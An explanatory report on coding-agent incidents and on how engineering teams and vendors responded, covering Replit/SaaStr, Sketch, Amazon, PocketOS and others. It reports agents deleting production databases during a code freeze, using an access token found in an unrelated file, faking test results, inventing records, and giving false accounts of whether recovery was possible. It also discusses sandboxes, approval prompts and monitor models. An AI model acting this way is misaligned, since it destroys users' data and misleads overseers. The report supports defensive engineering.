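# How engineering teams respond after coding agents cause production incidents

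## How coding agents come to act on production systems

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software, runs commands and calls outside services on its own, over many steps, until a task is done. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, and Replit, a website for building and hosting apps, has one built in. Programmers use them to fix bugs, change databases and set up servers. Since July 2025, several organisations have gone offline or lost live data, at least temporarily, after an agent did such work. Some have published accounts of what happened and what they changed. Whether those changes were good depends a lot on how the agent came to act on live systems.

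### The working loop

A coding agent's language model only produces text. An ordinary program called the harness sends text to the model and carries out the actions it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a few facts about the machine, such as the current folder. The model then outputs either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool, often a command for the shell (a text interface for operating a computer). The harness runs the requested tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can include hundreds of tool requests.

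Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a field to customer records. The agent reads the files that define the database, writes the change and runs a command to apply it. The command fails, the error message goes into the prompt, and the model outputs a different command. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes this loop as gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. These tools are useful mostly because they retry after errors, but this also means that when a command fails or is refused, the agent often tries another way to reach the same goal.

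A rule like "do not touch production" enters this loop as more text in the prompt. The model will usually follow such a written instruction, but nothing outside the model enforces it. The instruction may also be lost during the session, because models can take in only so much text at once and the harness replaces a conversation that gets too long with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation can get lost this way, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session. A rule in that file is harder to lose, but the model can still break it.

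An enforced limit, such as a database account without permission to delete tables, holds whatever the model outputs because software outside the model applies it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) explains that the blast radius, meaning everything that one mistaken action can damage, depends on what the agent is able to do, which a warning in the prompt does not change.

Users can undo only some of a coding agent's actions. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic states that the tool cannot do this for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployed applications. An agent may therefore make fifty reversible edits and one irreversible deletion in the same session, through the same loop.

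### Where production comes within reach

Software teams normally keep more than one copy of their systems. Production is the live copy, with the data that customers use. Programmers try things out in development and test changes before release in staging, which closely resembles production. The development and production copies can look very similar from inside a program. Replit's *Development and production* explains that an app on Replit finds its database through a setting called DATABASE_URL, which has the same name in both environments and differs only in the address it stores.

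A command that reads a database address from a settings file acts on whatever database the address points to. *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, by the database tools company Prisma, describes a case in which the settings file pointed to production and a request to add one field ended with 87 tables deleted. Neither the agent nor the tool checked which database it was connected to. Prisma also reports that when a safety warning stopped a command in its older software, the error message named the option that would override the warning. That is close to an instruction for an agent that uses error messages to decide what to do next.

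Coding agents most commonly reach production through the user's own permissions. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run in the same terminal. On a small team, the engineer who maintains the live infrastructure may well be able to change or delete it from a laptop, and an agent started on that laptop can do the same. Least privilege, the practice of giving a person or program only the access its task needs, would call for a separate account with fewer permissions for the agent, but setting one up takes extra work. The engineer Alexey Grigorev had not done so in February 2026 when, according to Fortune (2026), Claude Code destroyed the live systems behind his course website while he was updating a different site.

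Access tokens further extend an agent's reach. A token is a stored secret that lets whoever holds it call a service, and its scope is the set of actions it permits. Developers leave tokens in settings files and scripts, where an agent searching a project for context can read them. At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, an agent was working on a staging task when its credentials failed. According to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, the agent then found a token for the company's hosting provider in an unrelated file. No one had meant to give the agent this token, but it used the token to delete a storage volume that held production data. This account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane.

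Some coding agents can act on production systems because nothing separates those systems from development. SaaStr, a business community for software founders, was building an app on Replit in July 2025. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports that the agent had direct access to production and that the preview and development versions of the app shared a database. After the agent deleted live data, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

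Even when an agent has access to a production system, a human often has to confirm a destructive command through an approval prompt before it runs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes these prompts from the sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on commands. By default, Codex on a user's computer can write only to the current project and has no network access, so a shell command cannot reach a remote database until someone approves it or changes the settings. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, and that tools users plug in from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. OpenAI requires approval for destructive calls to such tools if the tool labels itself as destructive, so a database connector without that label could presumably make destructive calls without approval.

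Users can also switch the prompts off. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this option under names that begin with "dangerously", and people use it because they cannot leave a long task to run if they have to answer every prompt. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) appeared in March, the product asked by default before every file edit and shell command. In auto mode, a second model reviews most actions and blocks those that go beyond the request or touch infrastructure it does not recognise. The mode became available to all users in July 2026. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal, so users who want to approve actions themselves have to choose a different mode. The same document cautions that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

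Most of these details come from the companies that make the agents. Their documentation is good evidence of what the products are designed to do but weaker evidence of how people set them up, and most of the cases depend on that setup.

### Three routes to an incident

An agent can take the destructive action itself, as happened on Replit, at PocketOS and on Grigorev's course platform. This is the type of incident that makes the news. The damage happens within seconds, and session logs usually show which command caused it.

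A coding agent can also cause an incident without access to production, by writing faulty code that people then ship. The code goes through the team's usual review and release process and runs with the same permissions as the team's own software. An outage at the software company Sketch began this way. Even strictly separating databases doesn't rule this out. Replit's agent can no longer modify a production database directly, but when a user publishes an app, Replit takes the changes the agent made to the development database's structure, including deleted columns, and applies them to the live database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so preventing data loss depends on the user noticing a harmful change.

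The share of new code written by AI has grown fast at Google and Anthropic. Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, which humans then review, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic believes this overstates the real gain in productivity.

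Both companies sell the models in question and are probably far from typical. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* reports that developers at more than 500 organisations estimated that AI had written an average of 27.4% of their merged code in the first quarter of 2026. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* instead counts public pull requests (proposed code changes) that carry an agent's mark. In July 2026 these made up 26.7% of public pull requests in the programming language TypeScript and 37.6% in Swift. The count misses any agent-written code that nobody labelled. The four figures measure different things, so they cannot be combined into one share for the industry, but by any of them reviewers now read a great deal of code that no colleague wrote. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. The company has added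 an automated reviewer, which in a retrospective test would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

The remaining route is advice, where an engineer asks the agent what is wrong or what to do, gets a confident but mistaken answer, and acts on it using their own permissions. This nearly led to a second loss in the Replit case. After the deletion, the agent replied to SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. He tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded. Had he believed the answer, the data might have stayed lost, and the logs would have contained no agent action to account for the failure to recover it.

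Some incidents involve both an action by the agent and advice that a person accepted. Before the agent deleted Grigorev's database, it told him which command it was about to run and gave a plausible reason, and he let it go ahead. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public reports of agent failures and attacks, separates records in which the agent acted (380 of 487) from those in which a person acted on its output (36), and flags 113 records as debatable on this question. The second count may be small less because such incidents are rare than because they are harder to spot than a deleted database, since bad advice looks afterwards like an engineer's own mistake.

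### Postmortems and the choice of cases

After a serious failure, many engineering teams write a postmortem, which explains what happened, why, and what will change. Grigorev's postmortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (the extra 10% is for AWS, Amazon's cloud service), appeared in his newsletter alexeyondata and has the usual parts. It opens with a timeline, almost hour by hour at the start, then traces the events that led to the deletion, describes the recovery, and lists corrective actions, which are changes intended to prevent a repeat or limit its harm. With this list, a reader can check whether each change would have stopped the failure and whether it is still in place a year later.

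In a blameless postmortem, engineers assume that the people involved acted sensibly on what they knew at the time, and ask what made the mistake possible rather than whom to punish. One reason is that people who expect punishment leave things out. Grigorev's account is only partly blameless, since he writes that the incident was his fault. But the faults he lists are mostly conditions, such as backups he had never fully tested restoring and a database that was too easy to delete.

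When a coding agent causes an incident, teams can blame the agent itself. Crane reported that the agent at PocketOS, when asked to explain itself, produced a "written confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. The confession is striking but explains little. A model's account of its earlier action is more generated text, which may not match whatever led to the action. Even an accurate confession would not explain why a token in a stray file could be used to delete a company's production data.

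Five cases from July 2025 onwards are detailed enough to study: SaaStr's on Replit, Sketch, Amazon, DataTalks.Club (Grigorev's platform) and PocketOS. Each has an account from someone involved or from internal documents, and in each the organisation or its supplier stated a response that can be evaluated.

These conditions exclude many cases. Prisma's 87 deleted tables do not qualify, because Prisma names no organisation. Near misses and failures that a team repaired before customers noticed rarely qualify. The conditions also favour people who have an audience and choose to publish, as Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane did. A bank that restored a table from backup would have good reason to keep quiet. Suppliers who describe their fixes have products to defend, and angry customers have a grievance. Kumar and colleagues have a far larger collection, but they treat it as a selection of public disclosures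 that cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Five cases are even less suited to that purpose, but they can show in detail how particular failures unfolded and what the teams did next.

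## Replit and SaaStr: a production database deleted during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin, the investor who founded SaaStr, began building an app on Replit on 10 July 2025. Eight days later he posted that Replit's agent had deleted the app's production database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. Most of what is known comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots on X and his later articles for SaaStr. He never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack points out, so parts of the account rely on the agent's output when he questioned it.

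### Nine days in July

Lemkin was trying out "vibe coding", or building software by describing it to an AI in plain language. In SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production*, he describes the app as an executive contact database with advanced filtering, relationship mapping and automatic additions to each record. He had a prototype within hours. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025), a timeline drawn from Lemkin's posts, reports that by 12 July he was spending about 80% of his time checking the agent's work.

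The first warning came on 13 July, when the agent added invented people to the database and overwrote it without asking. From 15 July Lemkin tried to isolate each day's changes so he could keep what worked. The next day he learned that the agent had faked test results by writing the expected data into the code. Even so, on 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, and reported $607.70 in extra charges over three and a half days, according to an article from The Register reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025).

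The deletion happened that night. In a post of 18 July, quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin wrote that he and the agent had rewritten the core pages by the end of the previous day. He then wrote, "And then — it deleted our production database." Rebholz dates the discovery to the early hours of the 18th. The agent first replied that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it since Lemkin last logged in. When he pressed, it replied that it had changed the database without permission. Hackaday (2025) identifies the action as a database push, a command that alters a database's structure to match the code and can drop tables.

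Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* shows that the figures for the loss, 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies, came from the agent's answers. Lemkin has since repeated them as fact, and he would have been able to check them once he had the data back.

He recovered the database on 19 July, using the rollback that the agent had said was impossible, and resumed building the same day. On 20 July he tried again to freeze the code, but the agent broke the freeze within seconds. He then found that the agent could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database.

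It is less clear what Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters were about. SaaStr lists them as instructions to respect the freeze. In The Register's article, his remark about them follows a description of a different fault, in which the agent created 4,000 records of fictional people. The warnings may have concerned the freeze, the fictional records, or both. Either way, the agent did not follow an instruction he had repeated many times.

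The harm was modest. Lemkin was without the data for a day or two, and the app had no customers because he had not launched it. The Stack calls "production" a rather grand word for such a project, and Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom* reports that no actual user data seems to have been harmed. But other Replit customers had live users on the same setup and could have lost much more.

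### Why the freeze could not hold

A software team can enforce a freeze by locking the main copy of its code or by withdrawing permission to release. Lemkin had no such lock and relied on written instructions, which he repeated in capitals. He gave them in messages to the agent and in replit.md, a file of standing instructions, where one line read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr concluded in its account that a true freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture".

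The freeze might have mattered less if the agent had been working on a copy of the data. In its announcement of the later change, quoted by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Replit acknowledges that until then apps used "a single database for both development and live customer data", so any mistake in development also affected production. Lemkin accepts some blame for not realising this.

Replit knew about this weakness before July. It had listed separate development and production databases among its upcoming safety features in a post that its database supplier, Neon, linked to in May 2025, according to a summary by Plushcap, a site that condenses company blogs. In a thread on Replit's user forum, *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, a developer asks how to avoid breaking games that people are playing, and another user refers him to a Replit employee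 who was testing separate databases with selected customers. So Replit had probably already built much of the main fix, and the bad publicity may have brought its release forward.

### The agent's confession

Many news reports led with the agent's apology, in which it called the deletion a "catastrophic failure", rated it 95 out of 100 for severity and said it had "panicked instead of thinking". Like the PocketOS agent's later confession, these statements are poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

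Lemkin drew out the agent's admissions with leading questions. Tom's Hardware quotes one that already contained most of the answer, asking whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a code and action freeze. Goedecke writes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin also had the agent write a grovelling apology to Replit's support team. A language model will often respond to an accusation with an admission, because that is a likely continuation of the conversation. Torsten Volk, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, describes the model as predicting what "sounds right".

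At least two of the agent's claims were false. It said it had destroyed "months of work", but the project was nine days old. It also said that no version of the database survived, but the rollback then restored one. Hackaday repeated the false claim about recovery, reporting that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. The agent might have answered differently if asked again. Creative Collaboration's *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) explains that a model's answers about its own capabilities can vary even when the prompt is identical.

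The "panic" also appears in accounts of the cause. According to SaaStr's own analysis, the AI panicked after its database queries came back empty and then ran destructive commands. If the queries came back empty before the push, either they were faulty or the records were already gone, in which case the push did not delete them. Investigators could settle this with the command log and the database's history, but not with the agent's account.

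How a team explains the incident also affects how it responds. A team that thinks the agent panicked will probably write firmer or calmer instructions. Replit mostly changed what the agent could access.

### Separate databases

Masad announced the separation of databases on 20 July. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the change was a way "to prevent this categorically". The separate databases launched the next day as a beta for new apps, with existing apps to follow, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025). In the beta, developers had to move changes to production manually, as Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes.

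The rollout confused some customers. In the forum thread *Development Database?*, one user reports that the database holding his live customers' data was suddenly labeled "Development Database" and that he could see no production database. Replit had changed the display before moving his app, so customers like him did not yet have the protection the rollout was meant to provide.

Replit's current documentation describes a more complete system. Replit creates the production database when the user first publishes, and the agent keeps working on the development database. The agent can still read live data for most apps, but only through a read replica, a continuously updated copy that it cannot change. A push command like the one in July 2025 would now empty the development database, not the live one.

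Replit uses drizzle-kit, a conventional program that follows fixed rules, to make structural changes to the production database, according to Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. When publishing, users can try the new version on a temporary copy of production before they approve it. Replit still drops a column's data if a user renames the column and does not confirm the rename when asked.

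Older apps also kept some of the old risk for almost eleven months after Masad's announcement. Under the previous system, copying an app (forking it) also copied its database address, so the original, the fork and both published versions could all use one database. An agent working on the fork could presumably have damaged the original's live data. Replit shut these shared databases down on 8 June 2026. The protection covers only production databases that Replit manages. An app can use an outside database through an address the user has stored, and if the agent has that address too, development and live use may again share one database.

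Lemkin judged that the separation would have prevented his loss entirely, which seems right for the live data. It would not have enforced his freeze on 20 July, because the agent broke that freeze by changing code.

### Restore, planning mode and documentation

Masad also pointed to a one-click restore of the whole project, which already existed. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) explains how it worked two months before the incident. At each agent checkpoint, Replit recorded the state of the code and the database together. Neon kept the history of changes to the data, typically for up to seven days, and could restore the database to any moment in that period. Lemkin's rollback succeeded because of this feature, which Replit's quick-start guide described at the time.

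SaaStr credits Replit with strengthening its restore feature after the incident, but restoring live data now takes a separate step. According to Replit's current guide, a rollback leaves the database alone unless the user selects it, and even then restores only the development copy. To restore the production database, the user has to perform a point-in-time restore, which returns it to a chosen earlier moment. This separation lets a user undo a bad page design without erasing the week's orders, but it also means that a user in an emergency has to know which procedure to use.

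Restoring a database limits the harm of a deletion but does not make deletion less likely. Lemkin admits that he had no manual backups, and he concluded that companies should test their recovery procedures without relying on what the AI knows about them. A user can also remove a whole production database by mistake, and Replit now treats this as a soft delete, which its support team can reverse for seven days.

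Masad offered the planning-only mode in response to the complaint about freezes. Replit later released it as Plan Mode, which lets users discuss ideas and outline tasks with the agent without changing the code. Ordinary work happens in what Replit now calls Build mode. Masad had promised only a place to talk without risk, though Tom's Hardware took him to mean that a freeze command would now "actually stick". Lemkin wrote that such a mode would have let him keep asking questions during his freeze, but that it "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes". A user who returns to Build mode to fix one page still has only written instructions to protect the rest.

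Replit also gave the agent access to its full documentation, as announced in the changelog entry *August 1, 2025* (2025). Masad had said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which would explain why it didn't know about the rollback feature, but not why it answered so confidently. Access to the documentation makes a correct answer about recovery more likely, but the model may still misread a page or not look at it. Lemkin's comments to Fortune suggest that checking the agent's answers is a more dependable remedy. He told the magazine that if he had known how often these tools give false answers, he would have challenged the claim and found out that it was wrong.

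Separating the databases was therefore the only one of the four changes that removed a condition the deletion depended on. Lemkin publicly replied to Masad, "Mega improvements - love it!", but SaaStr was more reserved in its longer account. It still listed the code freeze as unsolved on all vibe coding platforms, and asked for complete logs of agents' actions and for experienced developers to review code before release.

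### The customer returns

After the deletion, Lemkin wrote, "I will never trust Replit again," according to TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database*. He was using it again a day later. *The brutal truth* reports three apps in production within 30 days, including a startup valuation calculator. A Replit customer story, *Jason Lemkin Transforms SaaStr with Replit*, reports seven after three months. In late 2025 he gave a talk at Replit about his first 125 days. By then, SaaStr (2025) counted more than ten apps and called the agent "part of my team".

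The app at the centre of the incident, however, was still unreleased after more than 100 hours of work when Lemkin wrote *The brutal truth*. He had built a user permission system so complicated that it failed and leaked data. After 100 days on the platform, he acknowledged in SaaStr that he had not managed to finish this first project, partly because he had chosen something too complex.

Lemkin had gone back to Replit, but he had also changed how he worked. The new apps were simpler. He worked out the calculator's statistics elsewhere and gave Replit only the finished results to display. He kept SaaStr's archive of more than ten years of articles on WordPress because he would not trust any vibe coding platform with it. If an agent wrecked the new site, the business would still have its content and search rankings. This protection did not depend on Replit's fixes or on the agent following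 instructions.

By 2026 he trusted Replit with much more. Masad joined him on stage at SaaStr's annual conference to discuss the agents SaaStr runs on the platform. According to SaaStr, one handles marketing and searched 8,000 registrations to write personal invitations, then emailed 331 investors. Another deals with more than 100 sponsors. Restoring a checkpoint cannot take back a sent email, and separate databases offer little protection against an agent emailing people by mistake.

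Lemkin's return is weak evidence that Replit's changes worked. He gives other reasons, including better models, his own practice and the convenience of a platform that handles hosting, databases and backups. By then he and Replit were also promoting each other. He has not reported another deleted production database, which is consistent with the separation having held, but his later articles are mostly about what the agents do well.

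## Sketch: an outage from AI-written code that passed review

Also in July 2025, Sketch, a company that made a coding agent of the same name, had an outage caused by one wrong word in its code. This time no agent acted on production. A language model rearranged some code, and the team released the change after it passed human review. Sketch published a postmortem, "Our first outage from LLM-written code", and the security researcher Bruce Schneier summarised the failure a few weeks later in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025). The best evidence about the fix is the team's public source code.

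Sketch already isolated its agent from the user's systems. According to the project's code repository, boldsoftware's *Sketch*, each session runs in a container, a sealed-off environment that the agent can wreck without harming the machine it runs on. The agent's work leaves the container as proposed changes that people then merge, so the container doesn't protect against faults in the code itself.

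### One changed word

The model was refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. According to Schneier, it moved a block of code from one file to another and changed a `break` to a `continue` on the way. Both words control loops, the parts of a program that repeat. `break` leaves the loop, while `continue` abandons the current pass and starts the next one. A simplified example (not Sketch's actual code) shows the difference:

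```
for !done {
    item, err := fetchNext()
    if err != nil {
        log(err)
        break        // after the move: continue
    }
    done = process(item)
}
```

This loop fetches and processes items until there are none left. If a fetch fails, the original version logs the error and stops, while the altered version logs it and immediately retries. If the fault persists, as with a missing permission, every retry fails and the program never reaches the last line, which is the only one that can end the loop. The loop then repeats thousands of times a second, using up processor time and filling the log with the same message.

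Those symptoms make a runaway loop fairly easy to notice, but tracing it to a particular release can be harder. The altered code behaves normally until something fails, so a new version may look healthy for a while, and engineers may not immediately suspect a change described as moving code.

The error was also hard to see in review. Programmers review changes in a display called a diff, which marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. Had the model edited the word in place, the two versions would have appeared one above the other. After a move, they appear in different files:

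```
old_file.go
-        log(err)
-        break

new_file.go
+        log(err)
+        continue
```

In a real change, dozens or hundreds of other lines with the same marks may separate the two versions. A reviewer would have to compare the blocks line by line, and most reviewers have learned not to bother, because people move code by cutting and pasting it, which leaves it unchanged. Git, the program most teams use to track changes, can colour moved lines differently so that an altered one stands out, but the reviewer has to turn this option on. The compiler won't catch the change either, because both versions are valid code.

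Automated tests might have caught the error, since a test that made one fetch fail would have exposed the loop. One reader who commented on Schneier's post was surprised that the team had relied on manual review, and suggested running the same tests on the old and new code. Another replied that tests of error handling are often not worth the effort, because the code is easy to read and the tests can be convoluted. Teams commonly work this way, which explains why a mistake in an error branch could survive both review and testing.

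### Copying instead of retyping

Sketch's agent edited files with a patch tool, to which the model supplied the text to replace and the new text. The agent couldn't cut and paste, so to move a function to another file, the model had to generate the whole function again and could get any word wrong.

Version 0.0.28 of Sketch added a clipboard to the patch tool, according to NewReleases' *github boldsoftware/sketch v0.0.28*. In *patch.go*, a source file from Sketch's successor Shelley, the model quotes the text to be moved and the tool stores it under a name the model gives. A later edit, to the same file or another one, can insert the stored text. The tool then ignores any new text the model supplies for that edit.

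The model still has to quote the code once, but the tool now checks the quotation and accepts it only if it matches exactly one place in the file, ignoring small differences such as spacing. If the model quoted `continue` where the file had `break`, it would get an error message and the file would not change. The check has a small gap because the tool stores the quoted text before checking it and keeps it even if the check fails. An agent that ignored the error could still paste the faulty copy.

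The clipboard can also help reviewers. The tool's description includes an instruction to use it even when the moved code needs changes, because this "distinguishes intentional changes from unintentional changes". The model pastes the code before editing it, so any difference from the original comes from a separate edit that a reviewer can inspect.

The tool therefore enforces exact pasting, but the model's choice to paste depends on a written instruction, "Always use clipboards when moving/copying code". The tool cannot detect whether new text is supposed to be a copy, so it won't stop a model that retypes a function instead. The clipboard is also optional in Shelley, and a simplified mode omits it, even though that mode is intended for weaker models, which probably need the clipboard most.

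Schneier thought that specific patches could fix this exact failure but that the larger problem was much harder. Later research supports him on the size of the problem. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from programming to music notation. After 20 interactions, even the leading models of the time had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were sparse but severe. Not all of them came from miscopying, and a clipboard would not help a model that misunderstands the code. *RefactorAssist* (2026) also reports that refactorings by language models often change a program's behaviour in subtle ways.

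Agents do better in other studies. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) found that they do well at refactorings specified in detail. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found that 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of human ones contained changes that could break other code. The Sketch outage shows that models can make a mistake people rarely make, in a place where reviewers have little reason to look, but not that models break code more often than people do.

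Sketch's developers have stopped maintaining it and now offer Shelley through their hosting service, exe.dev. The clipboard and the screen where Sketch's users reviewed code still exist.

### Asking for more careful review

The security writer Davi Ottenheimer drew a different lesson from the outage. *Let AI Dangle*, a post on his blog flyingpenguin, argues for human accountability in place of what he calls "technical cages". Accountability matters because somebody has to decide that code is fit to release, but even a reviewer who accepts full responsibility still has to notice `break` in one file and `continue` in another. For this bug, the clipboard is the better remedy because it doesn't depend on the reviewer being alert. Adding a second reviewer, as Amazon later did, gives the team another chance to notice the change, though the second person reads the same diff.

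Reviewers also have less attention to give than they used to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to developers' adoption and use of AI, but cannot tell how much of the rest came from AI.

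Total volume at the company rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved twice as many as before. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the data cannot show this.

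The company kept up with the higher volume by letting more changes bypass human reviewers. Thorough review did not get faster. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from about 63 hours before volume rose. Telling reviewers to be more careful would have lengthened the queue unless the company also gave them more time or fewer changes to read.

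This was one enthusiastic company with no cap on its AI spending, but similar signs appear elsewhere. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents and found that 61% had no recorded review. Only agents reviewed another 23%, and humans visibly took part in reviewing 16%. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which announces a product meant to relieve the problem, reports that customers say many pull requests "get skims rather than deep reads".

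Reviewers who know that a model wrote the code don't reliably look in the right place. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 participants (37.5%) changed what they looked for when the code was labeled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors from it and more style or consistency problems. A reviewer with that expectation would be less likely to notice a changed loop command.

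Automated reviewers don't get tired, but they can flag a problem and still approve the code. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) describes a test in which models reviewed patches that looked plausible but were wrong. In that test, 163 reviews raised a specific concern about how the code worked but passed the patch anyway. In one setting, Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, accepted 28 wrong patches, and 16 of those reviews had named the defect. A team could catch some of these cases by blocking any merge until someone has answered every such concern, but this would also produce more false alarms.

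Giving human reviewers an AI review may not help them catch the worst bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers with AI reviews found additional minor issues but no additional severe ones, and didn't save time.

Sketch's developers have nonetheless moved towards automated review. In exe.dev's *review the reviews*, Josh Bleecher Snyder describes his routine in February 2026. He asks an agent to write code and an agent to review it, without looking at the code himself. He reads the review and replies to its numbered points. The agent makes the fixes, he accepts them "unseen", and the cycle repeats until the reviews settle down. He then skims the final version and reports "rarely any surprises". This may work well for him, but a final skim is likely to miss a changed word in a moved block of code.

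### What a revert rate can show

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality as human review decreased. One of their measures was the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. That share fell slightly across the company, and developers who adopted AI did not write a larger share of the reverts. This is somewhat reassuring, because people would have had to undo many more changes if the unread ones had been mostly broken.

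A team that merges more changes can have more failures even if its failure rate stays the same. If it merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 20, then doubles its output at the same rate, it will revert 40. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 usage levels, adopting AI meant 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer and 1.4 times as many reverts. The share of pull requests reverted fell, but customers are affected by the total number of failures.

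Reverts are also a poor count of incidents. A team may revert a change because it dislikes a new button, or leave a change that caused an incident in place and fix it with another edit. The bug at Sketch needed a one-word correction, which a revert count would miss if the team changed the word by hand. A revert that ends a day-long outage counts the same as one that removes a typo. Bugs in error handling can also go unnoticed for months, until the error occurs. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects and incidents. They looked for extra bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes and found no clear excess, but they could not link a fix to the change that made it necessary.

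AI-generated code can do better than human code on one measure and worse on another. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) reports that AI-generated code had about 0.9 times the revert rate of human code, but about 1.3 times as many build failures and findings from sanitizers, tools that detect faults such as memory errors while a program runs. The functions that AI had largely written also used more computing resources over the year, and a slow rise in resource use seldom leads anyone to revert a change.

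According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), the analytics company Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams and reported in May 2026 that incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than individual output. Faros sells tools for measuring engineering work, so it has an interest in such findings. The rise also does not show that AI-written code caused the incidents. Surveys that ask companies to attribute outages to AI have similar trouble establishing the cause.

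A better measure would trace each outage back to the change that caused it. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company that does this for outages it can attribute to a particular change. Its engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day, and only a small fraction cause severe incidents. When failures are that rare, a company can have a good revert rate and still suffer a serious outage. With records that link outages to changes, a company could compare outages per thousand changes for AI-written and human-written code, and for changes that a person read and changes that nobody read.

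## Amazon: disputed outages and new controls on changes

Amazon investigates its outages through an internal process called Correction of Error. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), publishes only about one full postmortem a year, as The Stack points out. Amazon appears to have published none for three failures between December 2025 and March 2026. Outsiders know about them from anonymous employees, internal documents that reporters obtained, and two blog posts in which Amazon disputed Financial Times stories. Neither side is neutral, because Amazon sells the AI tools in question and its engineers may resent being pushed to use them.

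### Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, customers in mainland China lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending. The Financial Times made the failure public in February 2026, in a report that GeekWire summarises. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the system, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

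Cloud teams often describe their servers and settings in files, and a program builds the real systems from those files. When a system gets into a bad state, rebuilding it can be quicker than finding the fault, so the decision to delete and recreate it is less strange than it sounds. In a test environment the gap between deletion and recreation doesn't matter, but in production customers have no service until the rebuild finishes. The cloud consultant Corey Quinn describes the event as a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation, AWS's program for building systems this way, but *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) does not give a source for that detail.

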